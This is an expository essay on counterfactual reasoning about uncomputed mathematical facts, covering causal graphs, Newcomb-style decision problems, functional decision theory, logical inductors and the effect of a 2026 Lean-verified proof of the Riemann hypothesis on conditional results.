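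Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, tries to do without a privileged list of variables. The method starts with the set of possible outcomes and considers every way of writing it as a product of separate factors. The four outcomes of the three-bit example can be factored in four ways. Three correspond to the three pairs of roots, and the fourth treats the whole outcome as a single factor. The method then infers order from independence. If A is independent of B, and B isn't constant, A comes strictly before C in every model that fits. Garrabrant applies this to a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about odd concepts such as "grue". A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour chosen independently. "Bleen" means blue and 0, or green and 1, so it is derived from number and colour in the way that C is derived from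 A and B. Surgery changes one factor and leaves the others alone. It is undefined for C when A and B are the factors, because setting C to 1 doesn't specify which of them changed. The theory gives a precise meaning to the idea that some facts are more basic than others, but it infers which facts are more basic from probabilities, and it has no reasonable way to handle fair bits. When the bits are fair, A is independent of B and of C separately, but not of the two together. Garrabrant expects this pattern to appear often in logical induction, at least approximately, and describes the approach as far from ready for inferring logical causality.

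Another commenter on the 2018 post suggests averaging over all possible orderings. In the fair-bit example, giving equal weight to the two factorizations that have A as a root makes B and C each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. Conditioning on A = 1 with no other evidence gives the same probabilities, so the average discards the information that B and C were 0. The number of orderings also grows very fast with the number of variables.

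Calculating the answer under several factorizations and checking whether they agree is often more useful, and the commenter who proposed the simplicity ranking also recommends it. If a machine prints pi's digit and nothing else, its printout changes with A whether the modeller holds B or C fixed. Most of the questions about printouts and bets considered so far are like this. The choice matters when the outcome depends on several connected facts, for instance when a predictor uses one of them, such as a digit of pi, to decide what to put in a box.

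### What the answer depends on

Ruth and Tom agreed about the mathematics and still gave different answers, so a counterfactual about an uncomputed fact should come with a description of the model behind it. The answer to "what if A had been 1?" depends on all of the following:

| What it depends on | In the three-bit example | Is it the modeller's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The values of the facts | All three bits are 0 | No |
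| The logical relations between them | C = A xor B | No, but the modeller chooses which relations to include |
| The evidence and the computing done so far | The announcement and the earlier hints | No, once the reasoner has stopped to ask the question |
| Which facts become nodes | Odd or even, whole digits, or the sum of the digits | Yes |
| The probabilities | 1/2 and 1/2, or 0.3 and 0.1 | Partly, since evidence constrains them but rarely settles them |
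| The factorization | Which two bits are the roots | Yes, although unequal probabilities can rule out some pairs |
| How background terms enter the equations | Whether C has its own term, and what that term does when A changes | Yes, within limits set by the probabilities |
| The operation | Deleting an equation or changing a background term | Yes |

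## When the uncomputed fact is the reasoner's own decision

Holding the wrong thing fixed can cost a reasoner money when one of the connected facts is their own decision, though the same mistake does little harm when reasoning about digits of pi and √2. Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box always contains $1,000. The predictor simulates what the player would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and normally puts the million there exactly when the simulated player takes only that box.

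Drescher's predictor also picks a huge number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero. It fills the large box if exactly one of two things is true: the simulated player takes only the large box, or the digit is zero. The player knows i and the rules but can't compute the digit. There are now four bits:

- C is 1 if the player, on seeing the million, takes only the large box
- D is the result of the simulation, which is flawless, so D = C
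- E is 1 if the digit is zero, which has probability 0.1
- F = D xor E, and the large box is full if F is 1

The player looks and sees the million, so F is 1.

### How the choice seems to control the digit

In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, surgery on C also changes every computation that depends on C. When Drescher asked what "depends" meant, Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on C if supposing different outputs for C lets the player infer new facts about that computation, given what the player knows so far. The digit depends on C in this sense because the player knows that exactly one of D and E is 1. Taking only the large box makes D equal to 1, so the digit isn't zero, while taking both boxes makes D equal to 0, so the digit is zero.

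A player who badly wants the digit to be zero, perhaps because of a large side bet, should then take both boxes to make it zero. Drescher considers this plainly wrong, since nobody has any choice about a digit of pi. The reasoning favours taking both boxes even without a side bet, because D and E change together when C changes, so the million stays where it is and the player gains the extra $1,000.

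This is the three-bit example again, with C and F as the roots and E computed from them. If C and E are the roots instead, the digit stays the same and the box responds. Someone who takes only the large box and finds it full can infer that the digit isn't zero. Had the same person been a taker of both boxes, the large box would have been empty. The expected payoffs, assuming that a player who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000, are:

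| Policy on seeing the million | Digit not zero (0.9) | Digit zero (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

In the comments on Drescher's post, Wei Dai, who developed the rival updateless decision theory, added a billion-dollar bonus for a zero digit. This raises both expected payoffs by $100 million and leaves the difference between them at $799,100.

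One reader still wanted to take both boxes, arguing that everyone who does so after seeing the million has a zero digit and collects the bonus. These players win the most, and the player can apparently join them. Drescher answered by imagining many players with different digits. Of 1,000 who would take only the large box, about 900 find the million, compared with about 100 of 1,000 who would take both. The digit is zero for about 100 players in each group. Those who take both boxes after seeing the million found it there because their digit is zero, and a player with any other digit can't join them by choosing differently.

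Holding E fixed is not quite enough to get the better answer, because seeing the million also changes the player's probability for E. Suppose that the player, before looking, gave probability q to taking only the large box. In the abduction step of Pearl's recipe, the probability that the digit is zero becomes

P(E = 1 | F = 1) = 0.1(1 − q) ÷ [0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q]

If q is 1/2, the probability of a zero digit is still 0.1, and surgery on C gives the payoffs in the table. But if q is 0.05, that probability rises to about 0.68, because the player didn't expect to take only the large box and a zero digit is therefore the more likely explanation for the million. Surgery now gives about $322,000 for taking only the large box and about $680,000 for taking both. The two options are equal when q is about 0.1. So a player who was confident of taking both boxes will find a reason to do so, even while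 treating the digit as beyond anyone's control.

### Yudkowsky's repairs and Drescher's objections

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished. One possible repair was a complete graph of mathematical facts, showing which facts make others true. It would have arrows from D and E to D xor E, so changing D would not affect E. Yudkowsky found this intuitive but admitted that it wasn't "quite nailed down", because D is as constant as E, and changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

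Drescher asked what would keep such a graph free of loops, and doubted whether causation between mathematical facts was coherent. He also pointed out that anyone with a general method for answering mathematical counterfactuals would hardly need the rest of the theory, because they could ask directly whether taking one box leads to a million dollars.

Yudkowsky preferred to separate what the player learns by mathematical reasoning from what the player learns by observation. The player learned that D xor E is 1 by looking into a box, not by proving it. The box should therefore be a physical node with arrows from the simulation and from the digit's computation, and surgery on the decision would change the box but not the digit. His general rule was that once a computation has finished somewhere in the modelled world, its result becomes a physical node, and whatever the player learns through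 that node stays downstream of it.

The rule fits his earlier test for shared computations, which excluded the card whose number happened to match a calculator's screen. It also applies to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose a reliable informant tells a player that an opponent, X, will make the same choice. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant might have noticed the match by simulating the player and reading the paper. Cooperating wouldn't change what is written there. Some readers replied that once a match is certain, the reason for it doesn't matter, since only joint cooperation and joint defection remain possible. By that argument, a player told that their answer will equal the Nth digit of pi could choose the digit. Yudkowsky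 wrote that without some such rule, a decision would seem connected to everything the player observes, including "the price of fish".

Drescher's main objection concerned an automatic theorem prover that reports that a conjecture is true. If the report counts as an observation, the player may not use the theorem when working out what depends on the decision, which would lead to worse mistakes. If it counts as mathematical reasoning, the original problem returns. The predictor could simulate the universe in enough detail to prove that its laws and starting conditions put $1,000,000 in the box, and then tell the player about the proof. The player would then know by mathematics, without looking, that the money is in the box.

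Yudkowsky also considered a narrower version of the rule that escapes this dilemma. It keeps a piece of mathematical knowledge in the causal graph only if the player learned it from something downstream of the player's own decision. Most of the theorem prover's results would then be ordinary premises, but the proof about the box would not. However, the player has to know what is downstream of the decision before applying the rule, and the rule was supposed to help determine that. Drescher had already warned that this would be circular. Yudkowsky could only hope that the rule was a special case of something more elegant.

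One reader proposed a blanket ban on reasoning from one mathematical fact to another by way of an observation, and another replied with a game in which following the ban reduces the player's winnings. The player picks 0, 1 or 2, which a predictor foresees, and a hidden computation has one of the same three values. A display shows the remainder when the hidden value minus the player's pick is divided by 3. The prize is $1, $10 or $100, depending on whether the hidden value plus the pick leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. A player who infers nothing from the display wins $37 on average. A player who always picks one more than the number displayed, going back to 0 after 2, wins $100 every time. For instance, if the display shows 0, the player picks 1, so the hidden value is also 1 and the total is 2.

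Dai's approach handles both games by evaluating whole policies. He wrote Drescher's problem as a short program in which the simulation and the real choice call the same function, and asked which function has the highest expected payout. The calculation does not condition on what the player has seen, so the digit keeps its probability of 0.1.

Drescher thought this program might assume what it was meant to show. In another version, the predictor calls a separate function that happens to agree with the player's. Both programs match the physical set-up and give the same payout for the choice the player actually makes. They differ only in the payout for the other choice, and an agent using the version with separate functions would take both boxes. Dai answered that a real agent would consider every possible program for the world and look for those that call it with its current inputs. But such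 an agent would still need to know when code elsewhere counts as itself, which is the same question about equivalent programs that arose with the two calculators.

### Surgery on the decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares adopted a similar treatment of observations in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent has a probability distribution P and a graph G that contains logical as well as physical facts. After an observation x, it takes the action a that maximizes

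E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the payoff, and FDT(P, G, x) is a node for the output of the agent's own decision procedure. The agent uses the model to calculate its decision, and the model contains a variable for the result of that calculation. This is harmless, because the agent can include the variable without knowing its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

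The agent uses the observation x to select which node to intervene on, but does not condition P on x. In Drescher's problem, x is the sight of a full box, and the node it selects has an arrow to the simulation. The digit therefore keeps its probability of 0.1 whatever the player expected to do, and the payoffs are those in the table. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked, identifies conditioning on observations as the mistake in timeless decision theory.

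This gives the right answer only because the graph has an arrow from the decision to the box and none from the decision to the digit. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates P to represent a scenario where that sentence is true, but they did not know how to define one, so they take the graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for logical structure. Finding one is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it.

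They nevertheless call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and people are fairly good at noticing that someone is predicting them. An agent also needs to answer only questions about what would change if its procedure had a different output. This is a reasonable argument that useful heuristics exist, but it gives no way to check a particular graph. Soares and Fallenstein's earlier *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* tries both graphical models and proof search. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the missing account of counterpossibles as one of the theory's main challenges, alongside some very counterintuitive recommendations.

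The logical part of the graph matters more in some problems than in others. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that an agent choosing a decision rule in advance will take one box in Newcomb's problem even if it considers only physical causes, because the physical and logical models are the same in that case. The models differ when the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. A functional decision theorist treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own and cooperates, although neither twin physically affects the other.

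In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar (2026) tries to define more precisely what surgery on a logical node should do. An agent in a logical graph may already have observed effects of its decision, which is impossible in a physical graph because the effects of an action lie in the future. Hebbar's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller dying in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her once they reach town. A traveller who has reached town has already seen one effect of the decision about paying, which is the rescue. Hebbar therefore treats whether to cut the arrows into the decision and whether to forget observations downstream of it as separate choices.

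In Drescher's problem, forgetting the contents of the box matters more than cutting the incoming arrows. A player who conditions on each choice and remembers the million will take both boxes. If the player cuts the arrows but doesn't forget, the choice depends on q, as in the calculation above. A player who also forgets goes back to a probability of 0.1 for the digit and takes one box. Hebbar is unsure whether to cut the arrows as well as forget. This matters if someone proves that they will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Only Hebbar's version without cutting recommends burning the money.

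To construct the graph, Hebbar suggests starting with an intuitive guess and revising it until it fits the independences in the agent's probabilities. For facts the agent already knows, it can either use its probabilities from before it knew them or keep its knowledge and ask how much the shortest arguments for the facts have in common. The method works fairly well for Drescher's problem. Before the player looks, the box is much more likely to be full if the player would take only one, so the decision and the box can't be independent roots. This rules out the faulty graph, but only because a zero digit has probability 0.1. If the predictor had asked whether the digit was even, the decision and the box would have been independent.

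Hebbar's agent also never updates on observations but may update on logical arguments, so it has to distinguish working out an answer internally from reading it off a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly". Drescher used the theorem prover to argue against much the same boundary sixteen years earlier.

### Why a decision makes a poor root

The quadrillionth digit of pi is a convenient root because its derivation, which the model leaves out, is unrelated to the printer, the bet or the bettor's wishes. With a decision, the model leaves out the agent's evaluation of its options, which the agent carries out using the model itself. If the small box contained $2,000,000 instead of $1,000, the player would probably decide differently. An agent that is unsure of its own payoffs therefore can't treat its decision's background term as independent of those payoffs, and the Markov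 condition fails.

Ignoring this dependence can lead to a contradiction. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent with actions A1, A2 and so on, where each action's value equals its number. The agent has worked out that A7 is worth 7 and turns to A6. It reasons that it always picks the best action, so if it picked A6, A6 would have to be worth at least 7, which contradicts A6's actual value of 6.

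Surgery prevents this inference by cutting the link between the decision's output and the evaluation that produces it. It also prevents an endless regress in which the agent models its own choice to make it. Yudkowsky deals with other outside influences by having the agent condition on the starting state of its computation. For example, if a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, an agent that already knows it has the taste learns nothing more about the gene from deciding to smoke. This removes many of the violations of the Markov condition, provided the agent can observe its own preferences.

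A logical inductor doesn't solve the problem, even though it can give sensible probabilities to uncomputed facts. MIRI's announcement treats reasoning under logical uncertainty and reasoning about inconsistent scenarios as separate problems. Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the difficulty arises because an agent never observes what happens after actions it doesn't take.

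His example is an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and bets that the payoff will be $5 if the agent takes the $5, and even lower if it takes the $10. Each bet is void if its condition is false. The agent takes the $5, so the accurate bet is settled and the absurd one is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, so the agent may go on taking the $5 forever. The market is still a logical inductor, because nobody can profit from correcting the price of a bet that is always cancelled.

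In the comments on the post, Garrabrant's critics and supporters agreed that this particular agent can avoid the problem by using proofs, since it can easily prove that taking $10 yields $10. The example stands for harder problems, where the agent has to generalize from experience because it can't prove what each action leads to.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore by taking each action at random with some small probability. It then sees what $10 is worth and learns to take it almost every time. But an agent that faces many decisions may eventually cause a disaster by exploring, and exploration can also mislead it. Garrabrant adds a large reward for being predicted to take the $5, with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does. Suppose this reward is $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5. An agent that takes the $5 in 99 per cent of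 cases receives $5 + $99 = $104 each time. When it explores and takes the $10, it receives $10 + $99 = $109, because the predictor couldn't foresee the exploration. The agent concludes that taking the $10 is better and switches. Once the predictor adjusts, the agent receives about $10 + $1 = $11.

Random exploration makes the action behave like an exogenous variable, because its value comes from outside the agent's deliberation. The resulting data describe what happens when the agent takes the $10 at random, but the agent needs to know what happens if it is the kind of agent that chooses the $10, and a predictor responds to that quite differently.

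### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Some researchers have concluded that the question is flawed. Jessica Taylor argues that any theory of logical counterfactuals will be very limited, because reasoning about an inconsistent world must eventually reach a contradiction. She describes two alternatives to logical counterfactuals.

The more austere view is counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. While the agent deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, and it can ask what follows logically from each option. Afterwards, every conditional statement about an option it didn't take is trivially true, because the "if" part is false. The agent then has no use for such statements, and an observer with more computing power can't use them to judge whether the decision was good. Deliberation can also go wrong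 if the agent becomes certain too early that it will take the $5. It can then derive that taking the $10 would be a catastrophe, because anything follows from a false supposition, so it takes the $5 and makes its belief true.

Taylor's other replacement, which she preferred, is to let the agent's source code vary with its policy. Suppose a robot reads that its program is A and turns left. Later it works out that A always turns left in that situation, and wonders what would have happened if it had turned right. Taylor answers that it would have had a different program, and would not have read that its program was A. This world is consistent, but the supposition now requires a different past, since the programmers must have written something else.

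Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of their theory in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Their objection is weaker if the predictor scanned the agent to make its forecast, since it would then have scanned an agent using the different function. It remains strong for a separately built twin, because the twin would keep the original function even if the agent used a different one.

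A critic of Taylor's proposal raised a different problem. Suppose turning left has paid $10 every time, and the agent considers turning right. A program that turns right after such a history may be most likely to exist in a very unusual world, perhaps one where turning right pays $100. The agent would then turn right for reasons unrelated to its real surroundings. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program designed to maximize its reward would, with the same code, turn right. Her approach removes that contradiction, but the agent still has to decide how much of the world to keep the same, as it does when choosing roots.

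In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach, the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each option by its expected payoff under the worst of them. In the version that covers computations, a hypothesis describes which program outputs, including those of the agent's own program, can occur together with which states of the physical world. The agent evaluates a policy by looking at the combinations in which its program follows that policy, so it doesn't need to delete an equation or give a probability to its own choice. It still needs assumptions about the digit. If Drescher's player knows nothing about the digit, the worst case is $1,000 under either policy. The player has a reason to prefer taking one box only if the hypothesis makes a zero digit unlikely under both policies.

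Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2023 that a bounded agent should learn the value of its options from experience. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates the reward of the option it picks each time. Efficiently computable hypotheses compete to guide its choices, each specifying an option and predicting its reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and may ignore it only if those predictions turn out to be false. Garrabrant's trader could not trap this agent, because the agent would test a hypothesis that predicted $10 for taking the $10. The agent also learns to value bets on unpredictable digits of pi at their average payoff, without considering what would follow if a digit were different.

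This avoids logical counterfactuals, but the agent needs a long series of similar decisions, and the results depend on what it counts as an option. Suppose Drescher's game is repeated with a new digit each time. A learner that compares its rewards only in the rounds where it sees the million finds that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. It learns to take both, and then sees the million in about a tenth of the rounds instead of nine tenths. A learner that compares whole policies across all the rounds, including those with an empty box, finds that the policy of taking both averages about $101,000 per round and the policy of taking one averages about $900,100, so it learns to take one.

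## What happens to the model as the reasoner computes more

Further computing can change a model in three ways. It can settle a fact's value, show that the fact is a function of something the reasoner hasn't worked out, or connect facts that the model treats as independent. The example of the calculators multiplying 678 by 987 illustrates each change with numbers.

The traveller begins with a probability of 50 per cent for each of 669186 and 669168. Casting out nines checks a multiplication by replacing each number with its remainder on division by 9. The digits of 678 add up to 21, which leaves 3, and those of 987 add up to 24, which leaves 6. Since 3 × 6 = 18, the product must be a multiple of 9. Both candidates pass, because they contain the same digits in a different order, and those digits add up to 36. The check would catch about eight in nine random wrong answers, but it never catches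 swapped digits, so the probabilities stay at 50 per cent.

Multiplying the last digits is less work and settles the question. Since 8 × 7 = 56, the product ends in 6 and must be 669186.

So the 50 per cent depended on one skipped step. The probability of a tenth for each possible value of pi's quadrillionth decimal digit looks similar, but finding that digit would take a record-breaking computation. A modeller can't tell from a probability how much computation it would take to replace it with 0 or 1, and has to record that separately if it matters.

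The check raises the value of the traveller's bet on Mongolia showing 669186 from $5 to $10 and lowers the value of the bet on Neptune showing 669168 from $5 to $0. The two combined bets keep their values because those came from the link between the screens. The check doesn't affect surgery either, so setting the product O_P to 669168 still makes both screens show 669168 after the check.

### When a root acquires parents

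The result for the third calculator, which is computing Q = 679 × 987, is harder to accept. At first the traveller treats O_P as a root and computes Q as O_P + 987, so if O_P had been 669168, the third screen would have shown 670155.

Then the traveller notices that 987 is 1,000 − 13. Let T stand for 678 × 13, which the traveller hasn't worked out. Both products follow from it:

- O_P = 678,000 − T
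- Q = 678,987 − T

T must be 8,814 or 8,832, each with a probability of 50 per cent. If the traveller redraws the graph to match this shortcut, T becomes the root and O_P is one of its effects. Surgery on O_P now deletes the first equation but does not change T, so the third screen could show either 670173 or 670155. Finally, the traveller works out that T is 8,814. After the same surgery, the third screen is now certain to show 670173.

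| Stage | What the traveller knows | Chance of 670173 after do(O_P = 669168) | Chance of 670173 given O_P = 669168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q = O_P + 987 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Both products follow from T | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | T = 8,814 | 100% | Undefined |

Only the answer to the "what if" question changes between the first two stages. The probabilities of the screen readings stay the same, so the traveller still expects either 669186 with 670173 or 669168 with 670155.

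The traveller didn't have to redraw the graph, because the arrow between T and O_P could equally run the other way. A modeller who keeps O_P as the root gets 0 per cent at all three stages. But the traveller can't add T as a second root beside O_P, because with independent background terms, that model would give a 50 per cent chance that O_P and T don't add up to 678,000. A modeller who discovers an intermediate result therefore has to change the graph in some way, and has to choose how.

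### Links that the reasoner notices later

Suppose a fourth calculator is multiplying 339 by 1,974. The traveller has heard that the tens digit of the answer is 6 or 8, and gives each a 50 per cent probability. This looks like a new problem, so the traveller gives it a separate root. In that model, a bet paying $100 if the Mongolian screen and the fourth calculator show different tens digits is worth $50.

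339 is half of 678, and 1,974 is twice 987, so the products are equal and the bet is worthless. Once the reasoner notices this, the probability that both tens digits are 8 rises from 25 to 50 per cent, although the probabilities for each digit alone don't change. If O_P had been 669168, the fourth calculator would have shown a 6 in the tens place with a probability of 50 per cent under the old model and 100 per cent under the new one, which has a single node for both products. A reasoner who tracked only individual probabilities would miss these changes.

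Logical inductors can learn links of this kind well before they learn the facts themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an infinite series of groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true in each group and no easy way of telling which three. The inductor eventually assigns the sentences in each group probabilities that add up to about 3. Suppose all seven probabilities in one group are equal, at about 3/7, or 43 per cent. A model that treated the sentences as independent roots with these probabilities would give only a 29 per cent chance that exactly three are true. If the reasoner then refutes one of the sentences, the probability of each of the other six should rise to 50 per cent, but in this model it would stay at 43 per cent.

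### Good's dynamic probabilities

In his 1950 book, I. J. Good raised the problem of logical omniscience and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone, and chess was one of his main examples. The rules determine the result of perfect play from any position, so a player who can see the board has all the evidence. After ten seconds of thought the player may still judge that a position is probably won, and after ten minutes that it is probably lost, without either judgement being a mistake given the time available.

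The standard axioms of probability require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, even if the reasoner has not yet seen that they are equivalent. But someone who has not multiplied the numbers might reasonably give "the tens digit is 8" a probability of 50 per cent for 678 × 987 and, after a misleading tip, 30 per cent for 339 × 1,974, although the two products are equal. I. J. Good proposed applying the requirement only once the reasoner has seen that the statements are equivalent.

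Conditioning can't account for such changes, for the same reason that it couldn't explain how Mercury's orbit came to support Einstein's theory. When the traveller recalled that 8 × 7 = 56, a fact the traveller would have called certain all along, the traveller's probability for 669186 went from 50 to 100 per cent.

Dynamic probabilities also need a time attached. Before the last-digit check, 669168 had a probability of 50 per cent, and after it 669186 has a probability of 100 per cent. Someone who used both figures in one calculation would assign a total probability of 150 per cent to two mutually exclusive answers.

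### A counterfactual for each stage

A counterfactual about an uncomputed fact needs the same label. We can write

P_n(Y = y | do(X = x))

for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, according to the graph, equations and probabilities that the reasoner has at stage n. For the third screen, with the graph redrawn, the answers at the three stages were 0, 50 and 100 per cent. These don't contradict each other, any more than a forecast on Monday contradicts one on Thursday. But a reasoner about to stake money on one of them would like to know whether it will last.

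If the graph and equations stop changing, the result of surgery is a sum of probabilities, one for each setting of the background terms that leads to Y = y in the altered model. A logical inductor's prices converge, so this sum converges too. In the limit, every fact that the axioms settle has its true value except the one changed by hand, and the counterfactual has a definite answer. That answer still depends on the factorization. It is 670173 if T is the root and 670155 if O_P is. This stability comes from the modeller's decision to stop redrawing the graph, and the reasoner can't tell whether that decision was right by computing more.

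Conditional probabilities can fail to converge even when the unconditional probabilities do, because they are ratios whose denominators may shrink to zero. Suppose the reasoner is gradually becoming sure that X is false, and that P_n(X) = 1/n. Let the probability of X and Y together be 0.9/n at even stages and 0.1/n at odd ones. Both probabilities shrink to zero, as they should, but the probability of Y given X alternates forever between 90 and 10 per cent.

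On day 17, an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences might price the second at 1 cent and the two together at 12 cents, which would make the first 1,200 per cent likely given the second. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100 per cent. For convenience, they also set them to 100 per cent when the condition has a price of zero. They suggest this might be justified by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. So once the price of "the product is 669168" reaches zero, "if the product is 669168, the screens show 669168" and "if the product is 669168, the screens show 5" are both certain.

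Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ provably gives a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added. This is a strong result when ψ is consistent with the axioms. When the axioms refute ψ, eventually no assignment of true and false fits everything published, so no trader can count as making unlimited profits and the definition of a logical inductor rules nothing out.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as an example. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, they would have talked about elliptic curves that weren't modular. By the end of 1994 there was a proof, so logic also allows the answer that 1 would equal 2. Most people prefer the first answer. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to assign sensible probabilities in such cases while a proof is still a long way off, but they can't guarantee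 it. Someone who still wants the first answer after the proof might deliberately keep the probabilities from before it.

A reasoner who allows for mistakes never gives a rejected candidate probability zero, so the conditional-probability ratio stays defined. But as with the faulty checker, conditioning on that candidate then changes what the reasoner believes about the person who checked the product. Suppose the traveller is tired one day in ten, and gets a last-digit check wrong once in 100 tries when tired and once in 1,000 when rested. A wrong check always picks the wrong candidate. After the check, 669168 has a probability of 0.19 per cent. Conditioning on it implies that the check was wrong, which raises the probability that the traveller is tired from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent, whereas surgery leaves it at 10 per cent.

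More checks make this worse. Casting out elevens, unlike casting out nines, distinguishes the candidates. The product must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and 669186 does, but 669168 leaves 5. A traveller who has done both checks and still supposes that the answer is 669168 must explain two failures at once, and may start to suspect that they misread the question.

### The Riemann hypothesis, before and after its proof

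Mathematicians have recently gone through such a change with a much more important fact, the Riemann hypothesis. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line with real part 1/2, apart from some trivial ones. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

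For more than a century, number theorists have worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and sometimes what would follow if it were false. The function li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x, and the estimate is too high in every range that anyone has checked completely. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is nevertheless too low infinitely often, by showing that this follows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn completed a proof of a conjecture of Gauss's about class numbers, which measure how far unique factorization fails in certain number systems. Erich Hecke had already proved the case in which a generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, and Heilbronn proved the case in which it is false.

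On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize the zeta function. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

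The proof has different effects on the older conditional results, depending on how mathematicians reached them.

Theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then A" have gained the most, because A is now a theorem. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* puts the number of theorems that lose their "assuming RH" in the hundreds. Losing the condition doesn't necessarily make a result useful. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the hypothesis, that li(x) first underestimates the number of primes up to x somewhere below e^(e^(e^79)). That bound no longer depends on an assumption, but later work had already found a far smaller crossing, near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Results that assume a similar hypothesis for L-functions outside Dirichlet's family are still conditional.

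A theorem that has been proved both from a hypothesis and from its negation stays proved when the reasoner learns which is true. If the Riemann hypothesis is proved, for example, Littlewood's 1914 theorem still holds, and only the half of his proof that assumes the hypothesis is false becomes unnecessary.

The remaining results have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is false, then B", with no matching proof that B follows if the hypothesis is true. In classical logic, such a result is now true whatever B is, so it gives no reason to believe B. Its proof may still be worth reading, because many of these arguments show that a zero off the critical line would produce unusually large swings in the count of primes, and the same reasoning applies to other functions for which the question of zeros is open. The new proof also uses reasoning about what such a zero would imply. *The architecture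 of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean files, separates a hard estimate about sums over primes from an analytic argument that any zero to the right of the line would conflict with that estimate.

Conditioning on the hypothesis being false now leads to doubts about how its proof was certified, whereas a number theorist asked the same question in 2025 would have talked only about prime numbers. The certification rests on four findings: that Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. To test validity, the Lean and Mathlib communities used several checkers by different programmers, two of which come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Someone who supposes the hypothesis false and updates on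 everything known must conclude that one of these findings is wrong. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers earlier in the year, so a software bug would be an obvious explanation.

The Riemann hypothesis also shows that a fact's probability and its place in the graph can change at different times. The traveller found a parent of the product O_P before finding the answer, whereas most people got the answer to the Riemann hypothesis first. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, but Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that such checks don't explain it. Somebody who trusts the checkers but hasn't studied the argument should be practically certain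 of the hypothesis, and still has no intermediate results to draw arrows from.

Rubinstein's working guide for the zeta function deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two estimates for Dirichlet characters. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements whose proofs he has yet to write out. A reader who draws arrows in that order can ask whether the main inequality would still hold if the hypothesis were false, which hardly anyone could have asked before the proof. Under surgery on the graph, the answer is yes, because the inequality comes before the hypothesis. But a mathematician would probably say that either the inequality or one of the two estimates would have to fail.

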